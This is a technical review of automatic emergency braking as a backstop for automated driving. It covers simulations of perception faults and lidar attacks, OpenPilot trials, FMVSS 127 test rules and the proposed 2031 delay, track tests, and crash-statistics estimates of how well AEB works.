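Even a short interruption in perception can cause a crash. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car whose ACC and AEB used the same list of objects from a lidar. AEB braked when the TTC fell below 1.2 seconds. With correct perception, the car never crashed while following another vehicle on the highway. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, AEB braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision.

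The delay arose because the software treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and had to assess the danger again from the beginning. Because the braking threshold is so late, such a delay greatly lowers the speed at which braking can still prevent a collision. The car braked at up to 6 m/s² in normal runs. At that rate, braking at a TTC of 1.2 seconds can prevent a collision at closing speeds of up to 52 km/h, but braking at 0.6 seconds can do so only up to 26 km/h.

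A steady error in distance had a similar effect. When the lidar data placed the vehicle 20 percent too far away, braking began about half a second late, and the TTC fell below 1 second in 18.7 percent of highway runs.

The team also inserted phantom obstacles, which triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs. Nearly three quarters of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 38.7 percent of these runs, the time gap between vehicles then fell below 1.2 seconds, which increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

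Ganiuly and colleagues then tested three changes to the braking software without improving the lidar data:

- AEB braked only if an obstacle appeared in at least three consecutive lidar frames. This cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent.
- The software limited how quickly the braking force could change. This stopped the car from repeatedly braking and accelerating in 78.5 percent of the runs with that problem.
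- The car slowed down when its perception became unstable. In highway following with a vanishing vehicle, the collision rate fell from 27.3 to 9.4 percent, while the average trip took 6.8 percent longer.

With all three changes, collisions fell by 68.9 percent overall and false emergency braking by 54.1 percent. These figures don't show the harm from waiting for three frames. If the lidar produces ten frames a second, AEB has to wait 0.2 seconds after the first detection, which can be enough to make the car hit an obstacle it would otherwise have stopped just short of. Slowing down increases travel time but gives AEB more time when the missing vehicle reappears.

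Some of the reported numbers conflict. According to the paper, AEB braked only when the TTC fell below 1.2 seconds. It braked in 6.1 percent of the normal runs, yet the lowest TTC in those runs was 1.6 seconds. The perceived TTC may have differed from the true one, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The direction of the effects is plausible, but their exact size is uncertain.

### A driving system that makes its own mistakes

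Researchers can also let an imperfect driving system fail by itself instead of adding an artificial error. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) did this in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* with a neural network that uses camera images to steer a simulated car and control its speed. The network often drove into slower or stationary vehicles. In 64 percent of its frontal collisions, its last plan before impact included no slowing.

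The team added an AEB that used the same front camera but a separate object-detection network. A blocked camera would therefore affect both, but AEB could still detect a vehicle that the driving network had ignored. These are the average results of two runs through 150 traffic scenes:

| Outcome | Scenes without AEB | Scenes with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal or side collision caused by the car | 34 | 11 |
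| Car left the road | 22.5 | 29 |
| Car strayed too far from the recorded path | 10 | 12 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 15 | 24 |

AEB prevented about two thirds of the collisions that the car caused, but many of those drives still went wrong. In the first set of runs, the car caused a collision in 35 scenes without AEB. With AEB, only 9 of those scenes became fully successful drives, and in 11 another vehicle hit the car from behind. AEB also led to collisions in three scenes that the car had previously completed without trouble. The team built the system for a competition that penalized rear-end collisions only lightly, so the scoring rewarded cautious braking.

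The need to avoid false braking limited how many obstacles AEB could respond to. The team replayed recorded drives to see when different versions would have braked. An early version would have reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it would also have braked in 29 of 46 drives without an incident, mostly because of cars parked along the curb. The final version considered only obstacles within 1.3 meters of the planned path. It would have reacted that early in 29 of the 41 collisions and braked unnecessarily in 19 of 62 drives.

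Because this strip was narrower, some obstacles entered it too late or not at all. In one set of runs with AEB, 12 collisions remained, and 6 of them involved such obstacles, about 2 meters to the side. The team also tuned AEB on the same 150 scenes it used for testing, so AEB would probably do worse on unfamiliar roads.

AEB with its own sensor would not depend on the driving system's camera. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a braking monitor with a separate lidar, intended for speeds of up to 30 km/h. In simulation, the monitor commanded braking in 99.95 percent of avoidable conflicts with a vehicle ahead and 75.8 percent of those with a pedestrian-sized object crossing the car's path.

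Both percentages count brake commands, which can come too late to prevent a collision. For crossing objects that the monitor had already tracked for a few scans, the command came on average 0.35 seconds before the projected impact. The simulated brakes needed 0.2 seconds to respond and more time to build up force, so a command that late could stop the car only if it was moving at little more than walking pace. The team added noise to the measurements but did not make the main driving system fail. The results therefore describe only the monitor, not how often it would miss the same objects as the main system.

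The monitor also depends on the main system for the planned path, and it looks for obstacles along that path. This works well on bends. In a separate test at up to 30 km/h with an obstacle at the outer edge of the path, the monitor prevented every collision, while collisions still occurred in 36.1 percent of runs with a simpler detection zone. But if the main system plans a path off the road, the monitor checks that path for obstacles and does not brake if it finds none.

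### Steering errors and crossing traffic

Steering errors give both AEB and the driver less time than unwanted acceleration does. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated memory errors in OpenPilot's neural network. Errors that made the car accelerate led to a forward collision in 43.75 percent of runs, on average 5.3 seconds after the error began. Errors that steered the car left or right led to side collisions in 85 and 87.5 percent of runs, after 2.9 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would have 0.4 seconds left to correct the steering.

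The team searched for the most harmful memory errors, and random errors caused no accidents. The paper gives no results for AEB. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, AEB helped against steering errors only when a slower vehicle happened to be ahead.

The driving network tested by Hiratsuka and colleagues had the same weakness without any artificial fault. It left the road in 22 scenes without AEB, and in 19 of those scenes it also did so with AEB. Most of these departures were gradual drifts. Hard braking preceded only 3 of the 27 road departures with AEB, so AEB was rarely the direct cause of the increase from 22. In a few scenes, the car avoided a collision but then left the road or its path.

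The team considered a lateral monitor that would raise an alarm when the car strayed too far from the mapped route. It checked the idea on recorded drives:

| Distance from the route that triggers an alarm | Lateral failures flagged at least 1 second ahead | Successful drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 27 of 38 | 50 of 70 |
| 1 m | 19 of 38 | 30 of 70 |
| 3 m | 8 of 38 | 7 of 70 |

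No setting worked well, and the team did not use the monitor. Cars were typically only 0.67 meters from the route when they left the road, a distance well within the range of normal driving. Distance to the road edge would measure the danger more directly, but the monitor would then need a reliable way to locate the edge.

At junctions, errors in direction matter as well as errors in distance. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with perception errors. Missed vehicles, blind areas, delayed data, phantom objects and drifting angles all made collisions significantly more likely. A linear drift in perceived position brought the car closer to other traffic but did not significantly increase collisions. The study concerns the automated driving system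 rather than AEB, but an AEB system using the same inputs would receive the same wrong information about whether a crossing car is there and where it is.

### Two trials with real cars

Two small trials tested what factory-fitted safety systems do when OpenPilot makes a serious mistake. In the older trial, Sato, Shen and colleagues (*Dirty Road Can Attack*, 2020) installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry that kept its own AEB and collision warning. They fed OpenPilot false lane data while the car drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h), with cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs, five times with its front and five with its side. In ten runs without the error, it never touched them.

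The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detection as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the team never observed AEB braking. Even full braking when the warning sounded would only have reduced the impact speed from 45 to about 26 km/h.

Ten collisions in ten runs give 95 percent confidence that the car would crash at least 74 percent of the time under the same conditions. The result may not apply to other obstacles. Cardboard reflects little radar and looks like neither a car nor a pedestrian, so AEB might have reacted to a real vehicle. Sato and colleagues suggest that AEB also failed to brake because Toyota designed it to do so only when a collision is extremely likely. The late warnings fit the simulations better than the lack of braking does, because the boxes were not in the car's path until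 it had begun to leave its lane.

The newer trial used a 2020 Lexus NX and introduced an error in the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. In road tests, Zhou and colleagues found that the error made OpenPilot overestimate this distance by 15.3 meters on average. For the collision test, they built a model car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a real car's rear, and moved it with two small robots. The Lexus approached from 50 meters with its cruise speed set to 28 mph. With correct data, it slowed down and followed the model at about 5 mph. With the error, it hit the model even though AEB had activated.

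The AEB warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact. The researchers say this is too short for an average driver, but it should have been long enough for AEB. Even if the Lexus was still traveling at 28 mph and the model at 5 mph, full braking could have started as late as 0.6 seconds before impact and still prevented the collision. The paper does not report how hard the car braked, how fast it was going when it hit the model, or how many runs there were.

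The Lexus result is harder to reconcile with the simulations than the Camry result. The team corrupted the image data in OpenPilot, and the car's own AEB probably used separate factory sensors, so it should have had the advantages of independent AEB. The model car may explain the result, since plastic pipe reflects radar poorly and AEB may have had to rely on the picture alone. AEB may also have braked too gently, or OpenPilot's throttle command may have interfered with it. Repeating the test with a target that reflects radar like a real car, and recording the braking force, could separate these explanations.

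## Track tests of how current cars brake, ahead and at junctions

The standard targets in track tests reflect radar much as a car does, unlike the cardboard boxes and plastic model in the two trials with real cars. In the track tests, new cars stop dependably for a stationary car at city speeds, but much less dependably above 45 mph (72 km/h). They also have trouble with turning traffic. AAA tested four 2026 models at junctions, and three hit a car that turned into their path.

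### How a track test works

A test driver drives the car at a set speed toward a soft target, which the car can hit without damage, and doesn't brake. Instruments record when the warning sounds, when the brakes engage, and how fast the car is moving if it reaches the target. In its 2024 tests, AAA placed a target called the Soft Car 360 with its rear toward the approaching car and made five runs at each speed up to 45 mph and three at 55 mph.

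Five runs are enough to expose a poor system but too few to show that a good one is reliable. A car that avoids the target in all five could still have a true success rate as low as 55 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

The test conditions are close to ideal. US standard FMVSS 127 (eCFR) specifies a straight approach on a dry track with very good grip. It also requires clean sensors and the malfunction light to be off. Testers don't run the test in rain or fog, or while driving toward a low sun. They keep vehicles and objects other than the targets at least 7.4 meters from the car's path on either side, so the software has little else to confuse with the target.

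A track test therefore measures AEB's miss rate when it is tested alone. That rate can be much higher after an upstream perception failure, as explained in the reliability argument, so the track result is best read as an upper limit on how well AEB can perform in such cases.

The test is pessimistic in one respect for distracted drivers, because they may look up at the warning and brake or steer, helping the car avoid some collisions that AEB alone would not.

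### What the US standard requires

FMVSS 127 requires a car to avoid touching the target in all of these tests:

| Threat | Speed of the tested car | Movement of the target | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, driver does not brake | 10–80 km/h | None | Day |
| Stopped vehicle, driver brakes weakly | 70–100 km/h | None | Day |
| Slower vehicle, driver does not brake | 40–80 km/h | 20 km/h | Day |
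| Slower vehicle, driver brakes weakly | 70–100 km/h | 20 km/h | Day |
| Braking vehicle, with and without driver braking | 50 or 80 km/h | Same speed, then brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | None | Day and night |
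| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and night |

The standard requires cars to avoid collisions at up to 100 km/h (62 mph), but above 80 km/h this applies only if the driver brakes too, a condition that news reports often omit. In those tests, the tester presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. At 0.4 g alone, a car needs 98 meters to stop from 100 km/h, so AEB usually has to add a good deal of braking force. A driver who is asleep, or who trusts a Level 2 system to brake, may not press the pedal at all, and the standard then guarantees a stop only at speeds up to 80 km/h.

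AEB must also "operate" at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (90 mph) when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. But beyond the tested speeds, the standard doesn't limit the impact speed. A car that always brakes fully at a TTC of 1.23 seconds would just manage to stop behind a stationary vehicle from 80 km/h, but from 145 km/h it would hit that vehicle at 97 km/h.

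The tests with a braking vehicle leave the tested car the least room. It follows 12 to 40 meters behind, a range NHTSA chose to match Euro NCAP's. At 80 km/h, a car covers 12 meters in about half a second. If the vehicle ahead immediately slowed at 0.5 g, the following car would need to be braking at 9 m/s² within 1.5 seconds to avoid a crash, or within 2.8 seconds if the gap were 40 meters.

All the tests with vehicles take place in daylight, and the vehicle ahead always faces the same way as the tested car. A car can therefore meet the standard without braking for a vehicle in the dark, an oncoming vehicle or one crossing at a junction. The pedestrian tests include darkness, at no more than 0.2 lux, with separate runs for low and high beams.

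### Why one failed run matters

Carmakers asked NHTSA to pass a car that succeeds in, for example, five runs out of seven, because AEB doesn't start braking at exactly the same moment each time. In NHTSA's research with three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h that would have just stopped in time hits the target at about 20 km/h if it starts braking 0.15 seconds later.

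NHTSA refused, so a single contact is a failure. If a car touches the target in 1 percent of runs and NHTSA makes 50 runs, the car has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once. Carmakers will therefore want their cars to brake earlier or harder than an average run requires.

But the proposed rule would be very lenient. A car that hits the target in one run out of five on average would still have an 85 percent chance of passing by avoiding it in at least five runs out of seven.

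NHTSA estimates that even an impact at up to 5 mph (8 km/h) gives a pedestrian a 75 percent chance of minor injury, a 4 percent chance of moderate injury and a 1 percent chance of something worse.

UN Regulation No. 152, the corresponding rule for cars in many other countries, is less strict. It covers speeds up to 60 km/h but requires the car to avoid hitting a stationary car only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, it allows an impact at 35 km/h.

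### The proposed delay to 2031

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031, and the deadline for small ones from 2030 to 2032. It mainly cited preliminary tests for its car ratings, in which model year 2025 vehicles had difficulty at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." The agency also wants data on false braking (see the section on reliability).

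NHTSA had been more optimistic in its November 2024 reply to the carmakers, where it cited a car that sold for less than the market average. That car avoided contact in all but three of the five tests with a braking vehicle ahead, and in those three it touched the target at about 5 km/h or less. It also avoided contact in every other scenario. No carmaker had designed its 2023 models for the standard, so NHTSA expected carmakers to correct such shortfalls by 2029.

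These statements are compatible, because the first was about the best car and the second is about how consistently current cars perform. One model's near success shows that the requirements are achievable, but not that every manufacturer can make all its models pass every run. The 2026 announcement gives no pass rates, so it's hard to judge whether most models narrowly fail or fall far short.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) objects to the extension because carmakers originally had more than five years to prepare and still have almost three. It notes that about 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group finds the delay confusing when the Department of Transportation is speeding up approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

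The 90 percent figure is weak evidence because it includes systems far below the standard. The argument about timing is stronger. A deadline three years away is meant to make carmakers improve their systems, so the fact that 2025 models would fail does not by itself justify moving it.

The proposal adds to existing uncertainty. In April, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) described in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* how litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure when the standard would take effect and in what form. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

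### Stopped and slower cars ahead

AEB has quickly become better at avoiding a stationary target ahead, the threat it was first built for. For AAA's *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New*, testers drove cars from model years 2017 and 2018 and their 2024 successors toward the same stationary target on the same day. At speeds up to 35 mph (56 km/h), the older cars avoided it in 51 percent of runs and the newer cars in all of them. Because the cars were tested under the same conditions, the weather or the track is unlikely to explain the difference.

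Systems differ mainly at higher speeds. In IIHS tests that NHTSA cites, the share of models that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h (43 mph) rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models. A different selection of cars may explain some of the increase, but such a large change in one year probably reflects real progress.

AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) adds an earlier comparison at 30 and 40 mph:

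| Tests with a stationary car | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, 2022 | 30 mph | 17 of 20 runs without contact |
| AAA, 2022 | 40 mph | 6 of 20 runs without contact |
| AAA, 2017–2018 models | 12–35 mph | 51% of runs without contact |
| AAA, 2024 models | 12–35 mph | 100% of runs without contact |
| IIHS, 2023 models | 43 mph | 10% of models avoided contact in every run |
| IIHS, 2024 models | 43 mph | 56% of models avoided contact in every run |
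| AAA, 2024 models | 45 mph | 3 of 4 cars avoided the target |
| AAA, 2024 models | 55 mph | None of those 3 cars avoided the target |

In 2022 track tests, the success rate of automatic emergency braking fell from 85 percent at 30 mph to 30 percent at 40 mph. The stopping distance is 78 percent longer at 40 mph, so a system that starts braking only slightly earlier than it would at 30 mph can't stop in time.

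AEB still slowed the cars in runs where it failed to prevent a collision. According to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, it cut the impact speed in those runs by 86 percent at 30 mph and by 62 percent at 40 mph. That leaves impacts at roughly 4 and 15 mph. A car that slows from 40 to 15 mph loses about 86 percent of its kinetic energy.

Late braking only partly explains the collisions at 55 mph. With full braking at 9 m/s², a car has to start by a time to collision of about 1.4 seconds. In AAA's tests, the earliest braking at that speed began at 2.6 seconds, when an average of 4.7 m/s², about half of full force, would have been enough to stop in time. Since none of the cars avoided the target, at least one detected it early enough but then braked too gently for too long. Carmakers could fix this with different braking software, but the cars would then brake harder in false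 alarms too.

NHTSA's tests with a braking vehicle ahead also had mixed results. At 80 km/h with a 12-meter gap, one car avoided contact in every run and another in two runs out of five. With a 40-meter gap, several 2022 models avoided contact in almost all tests, and one did so in all of them. The gap mattered because it determined how much time AEB had to respond once the vehicle ahead began to slow.

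### Motorcycles and semi-trailers

A system that recognizes the back of a car well may still have trouble with other vehicles. A motorcycle fills only a small part of the lane, and the high rear of a semi-trailer is easier to mistake for an overhead sign.

IIHS has therefore added motorcycles, semi-trailers and higher speeds to its front crash prevention test. According to Consumer Reports, a car needs a grade of "good" or "acceptable" in this test, and a "good" grade for avoiding pedestrians, to earn the institute's top award for 2026. FMVSS 127 uses only car and pedestrian targets, so the award gives US carmakers an incentive beyond the law to make cars brake for motorcycles and semi-trailers.

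However, manufacturers can sell cars that don't earn the award. The overall grade also combines results for several targets and speeds, so the result for a stopped trailer at the highest speed could be worse than the grade. A buyer judging AEB as a backstop for a Level 2 system on a highway would want to know that result.

### Pedestrians and cyclists in the dark

AEB can fail in the dark at a speed where the brakes could easily have stopped the car. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems* by driving a 2023 Toyota RAV4 and a 2023 Subaru Forester at 50, 60 and 70 km/h toward a bicycle target moving in the same direction, by day and at night.

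During the day, both cars avoided or nearly avoided hitting the bicycle. They did as well at night with high beams, but with low beams, AEB barely reduced their speed.

The software didn't recognize the bicycle in time. Poor brakes or a lack of distance cannot explain the result, because only the headlights differed between the two night tests. A human driver is also especially likely to miss a cyclist in this situation, so it shows how two layers that share no parts can fail together.

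The weakness matters because a car and a bicycle traveling along parallel paths accounted for 57 percent of fatal US collisions between one car and one cyclist from 2018 to 2022, according to an analysis by Kidd and colleagues. In the cases with speed estimates, the car was most often traveling at least 65 km/h. They estimate that AEB could address 600 fatal crashes a year if it performed well in every crossing and parallel scenario. That figure is an upper limit based on the number of relevant crashes, and current cars would prevent fewer.

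FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid pedestrians at night with low beams, but it doesn't cover bicycles. NHTSA is studying them, and Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) tested AEB with two-wheeled road users for the agency in *An evaluation of light-vehicle automatic emergency brake system responses*.

Clothing can also affect detection. AAA (2025) tested 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) with an adult pedestrian target crossing at a right angle in either ordinary clothes or a road worker's high-visibility outfit. Greg Brannon, AAA's engineering director, calls recent improvements promising but reports mixed performance with high-visibility clothing (*AAA*, AASHTO Journal).

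Reflective strips make a person easier for a driver to notice, but they change the outline that an AEB camera has to recognize. Humans and cameras may therefore have trouble detecting different pedestrians. This is useful if the human is watching the road, but dangerous if a supervisor has come to rely on the car to react to a roadside worker.

### Cars crossing at a junction

AEB prevented no crashes in the two junction scenarios tested in AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022). In one, the tested car drove straight toward a car crossing at a right angle. In the other, it turned left in front of an oncoming car. AEB neither warned the driver nor slowed the car in any run.

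This failure differs from those at 40 mph, where AEB usually detected the danger but started braking too late. At the junction, the software apparently didn't classify the other car as a threat, so better brakes would not have helped.

According to AAA, the two scenarios accounted for 39.2 percent of deaths in US crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, excluding crashes in which the striking vehicle first skidded or left the road.

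By November 2026, AAA had tested four 2026 models with AEB designed to work at junctions, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). All four avoided a collision in standardized left-turn tests, but three of them hit an oncoming car that unexpectedly turned into their path.

The improvement since 2022 is real, but AAA chose models with junction AEB, so the results don't represent the average new car. Four cars are also too few to estimate how many such models would fail. Even if they were a random sample, one success out of four would be consistent with anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent of such models avoiding the turning car.

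### Why one turn is easier than the other

The likely explanation for AAA's result is that a car can measure its own movements much better than those of other cars. When the tested car turns left, as in AAA's 2022 test, its software can use the car's steering angle and speed. The oncoming car is easy to predict because it moves in a straight line at a steady speed.

When the oncoming car turns instead, a prediction based on its current course shows it passing safely in the next lane until the turn begins. AEB could brake for every oncoming car that might turn, but it would brake constantly on a two-lane road.

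The turning car also usually needs less distance to stop. At 20 km/h, it can stop in 1.7 meters, often before it enters the other lane, while a car going straight at 50 km/h needs 10.7 meters. Suppose the tested car is going straight at 50 km/h and its software recognizes the other car's turn when that car's front is 2 meters from the tested car's path. At 20 km/h, the turning car covers those 2 meters in 0.36 seconds. If the two cars would meet just as the turning car enters the path, the tested car would hit it at about 37 km/h even with immediate full braking.

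Crossing movement by itself is not the main difficulty. In the study by Kidd and colleagues, both cars completely or nearly avoided a bicycle crossing at 15 km/h in daylight while they drove at 40 to 60 km/h. Both were 2023 models, hardly newer than the cars that did not react to a crossing car in AAA's tests.

The viewing angle may be part of the reason. When a car at 60 km/h and a bicycle at 15 km/h are on course to collide at right angles, the bicycle appears 14 degrees off straight ahead from the car, or 21 degrees if the car is going 40 km/h. Both angles are much smaller than the 45 degrees for two cars at equal speeds, so the bicycle is more likely to be within the camera's view. A fast crossing car also comes from farther away, so a building or parked van is more likely to hide it until just before the collision.

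Another possible reason is that carmakers trained and tuned their software for crossing cyclists before crossing cars. Euro NCAP's junction tests give manufacturers who sell in Europe a reason to develop AEB for crossing cars too. But a published test has a fixed geometry and a limited range of speeds. AAA's unexpected-turn test shows why success in such a test is poor evidence of how a car will brake in a slightly different conflict.

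### Lane tests measure other functions

Track tests also treat lane departures separately, and these tests mostly measure steering. In Euro NCAP's lane tests, the car drifts sideways at well below 1 m/s toward a line, the edge of the road or another vehicle's path, and testers check whether emergency lane keeping brings it back. As with the EU rule, the drift is so slow that a good result is little evidence that the system could correct an abrupt steering error.

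US ratings are only starting to cover these functions. NHTSA (2025) postponed a planned ratings update by one model year, to 2027. The update adds pedestrian AEB, lane keeping assistance, and two blind spot functions, one that warns the driver about a vehicle in the next lane and one that intervenes.

AEB tests exclude lane departures almost by definition. FMVSS 127 requires the tester to keep the car within 0.3 meters of a straight path toward a vehicle and to turn it no faster than 1 degree a second before the warning. The car in the physics example turns at 6.4 degrees a second, so a tester would have to discard that run.

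Standard AEB tests never involve steering, so their results don't show how often emergency braking prevents a lane departure. Lane-keeping tests involve only gentle drift. A driver assistance system can therefore get top marks in both and still leave its lane after a steering error.

### Failures that standard tests leave out

Under FMVSS 127, a sensor problem is grounds for not testing a car, so the results don't show how AEB brakes with a dirty or blocked sensor. In 2024, carmakers asked NHTSA for a procedure to test the required malfunction warning, but NHTSA declined. Its November 2026 proposal includes such a procedure.

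This would be a useful addition, since an undetected blockage could disable AEB without the driver knowing. But it would test the warning but not the braking, and would do little to address errors made by a working sensor.

Official tests also provide little evidence of how well AEB works when a Level 2 system fails. FMVSS 127 allows testers to leave ACC on, and a car that slows down early under ACC will pass without needing AEB. The standard has no test in which ACC fails to slow down because it has missed the vehicle, which is the important case for a backstop.

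The standard also has no test in which a throttle or steering command conflicts with AEB. Such a conflict may have contributed to the collision in the Lexus trial.

Testers could run a more relevant test with existing equipment. They could drive a car under Level 2 control toward a standard soft target, corrupt the distance that the Level 2 system receives, and record whether AEB still brakes and how hard. They could then repeat the test with the correct distance but a false throttle command. Comparing the two results would show how much AEB depends on the perception it is supposed to back up. For most cars, though, testers would need the manufacturer's help to access the system's internal data.

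## What crash statistics show about frontal, crossing and lane-departure crashes

Crash records cover conditions that track tests leave out, such as rain, dirty sensors and drivers looking at their phones. In the United States, cars with AEB run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without it. Lane keeping assistance prevents only about 5 percent of the crashes in which a single car leaves the road.

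Most of these crashes probably involved people driving without automation, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how well AEB backs up a car's own perception.

### How researchers estimate crashes that never happened

Police reports don't include crashes that AEB prevented, and researchers seldom know how far each car has traveled. They therefore use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares a type of crash that AEB should prevent, usually running into the vehicle ahead, with one that it should not affect, usually getting hit from behind. A car that spends more time in heavy traffic will have more crashes of both types, so the ratio between them largely cancels out differences in exposure.

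The largest study of this kind is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs its analyses. For this study, MITRE matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. These are the counts for crashes between two vehicles:

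| | Car hit the vehicle ahead | Another vehicle hit the car from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The effect of AEB follows from the two ratios:

reduction = 1 − (0.316 ÷ 0.756) = 58 percent

This raw figure is too high, because cars with AEB are newer on average and newer cars have fewer crashes anyway. PARTS adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, the road, vehicle type and model year, among other factors. That lowered the estimate to 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50.

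The narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for differences that PARTS could not measure. For example, cautious drivers may be more likely to buy cars with AEB.

### Whether AEB makes rear impacts more likely

The method assumes that AEB doesn't change how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. Frequent false braking could make that assumption wrong. If AEB made these rear impacts 10 percent more common, the true reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead would be 44 percent instead of 49.

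In *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), PARTS tested the usual method against one based on the mileage of individual cars. The mileage-based estimate was 50 percent and the usual method gave 48 percent, according to *PARTS*, NHTSA's web page on the partnership. If AEB had caused many rear impacts, the usual method would have given the higher figure. Taken literally, the two results imply that other vehicles hit cars with AEB from behind about 4 percent less often per mile. A difference this small could easily be due to chance or to the adjustments, but there is no sign of an increase.

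Abrupt braking causes rear-end crashes when it is common enough. Red-light cameras, for example, lead some drivers to stop suddenly. IIHS researchers combined 35 studies of these cameras and estimated that they would increase rear-end crashes at the junctions by 21 percent if no cars had AEB and by 14 percent if every car had it (*Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*, 2025). AEB in the following cars would therefore offset about a third of the increase.

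The reassuring result for AEB on rear impacts may not apply to a car whose driving system makes frequent mistakes, because AEB would have to brake much more often. Rear impacts did increase in the simulation by Hiratsuka and colleagues.

### Running into the vehicle ahead

Newer cars with AEB do somewhat better. The estimated reduction was 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. The second figure is less certain because almost all recent cars have AEB, which leaves few similar cars without it for comparison. From model year 2020, PARTS assumed that crash rates without AEB would have kept falling at the same pace as in older cars that lacked it.

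Performance in track tests also carries over to traffic to some extent. PARTS found smaller crash reductions for models that failed NHTSA's rating tests, one of which involves driving at 45 mph behind a vehicle traveling at 20 mph. AEB was also about 4 percent more effective for each 1,000-pound (450 kg) decrease in a vehicle's maximum loaded weight. This may be because heavier vehicles need more distance to stop, but many of them are pickups, which differ from cars in other ways too.

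The 49 percent must include some crashes that drivers prevented themselves after an alert, because every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning (FCW). It may also include some effect of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which can slow the car before an emergency develops. PARTS did not adjust for ACC, and cars with AEB may be more likely to have it.

Some of the crashes counted as prevented may also have happened, but at such low speed that nobody called the police. The people involved still benefited, but AEB did not avoid contact in those cases.

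*Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), from the German insurers' accident research institute (UDV), reports a similar effect based on much less data. It covers crashes from 2011 to 2022 that injured someone and cost at least €15,000. Collisions with a vehicle moving ahead or waiting made up a quarter of the 2,562 crashes in which no car had AEB, compared with 12.5 percent of the 160 crashes in which every car had it.

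If AEB didn't affect the other crashes, this corresponds to a reduction of about 57 percent. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 percent, and UDV, unlike PARTS, did not adjust for the age of the cars. The estimate is a useful check from another country but adds little precision.

UDV also found that in rear-end collisions between two vehicles, 68 percent of the cars with AEB had braked before the impact, compared with 42 percent of those without it. AEB therefore probably reduced the severity of many collisions that it did not prevent.

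AEB helped less when another vehicle cut in. Cut-in crashes made up 9 percent of the two-vehicle rear-end collisions without AEB and 20 percent of those with it. This share can rise without AEB causing any cut-in crashes, because AEB prevents other rear-end collisions. A plausible reason AEB helps less in these crashes is that a vehicle cutting in leaves a short gap, and the sensors may not detect it until it is almost in the lane.

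### Injuries and the difference between forward and lateral crashes

In November 2025, PARTS used the same vehicles to estimate effects on injuries. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives these reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Function and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
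|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: car hits the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB: car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning only: car leaves the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
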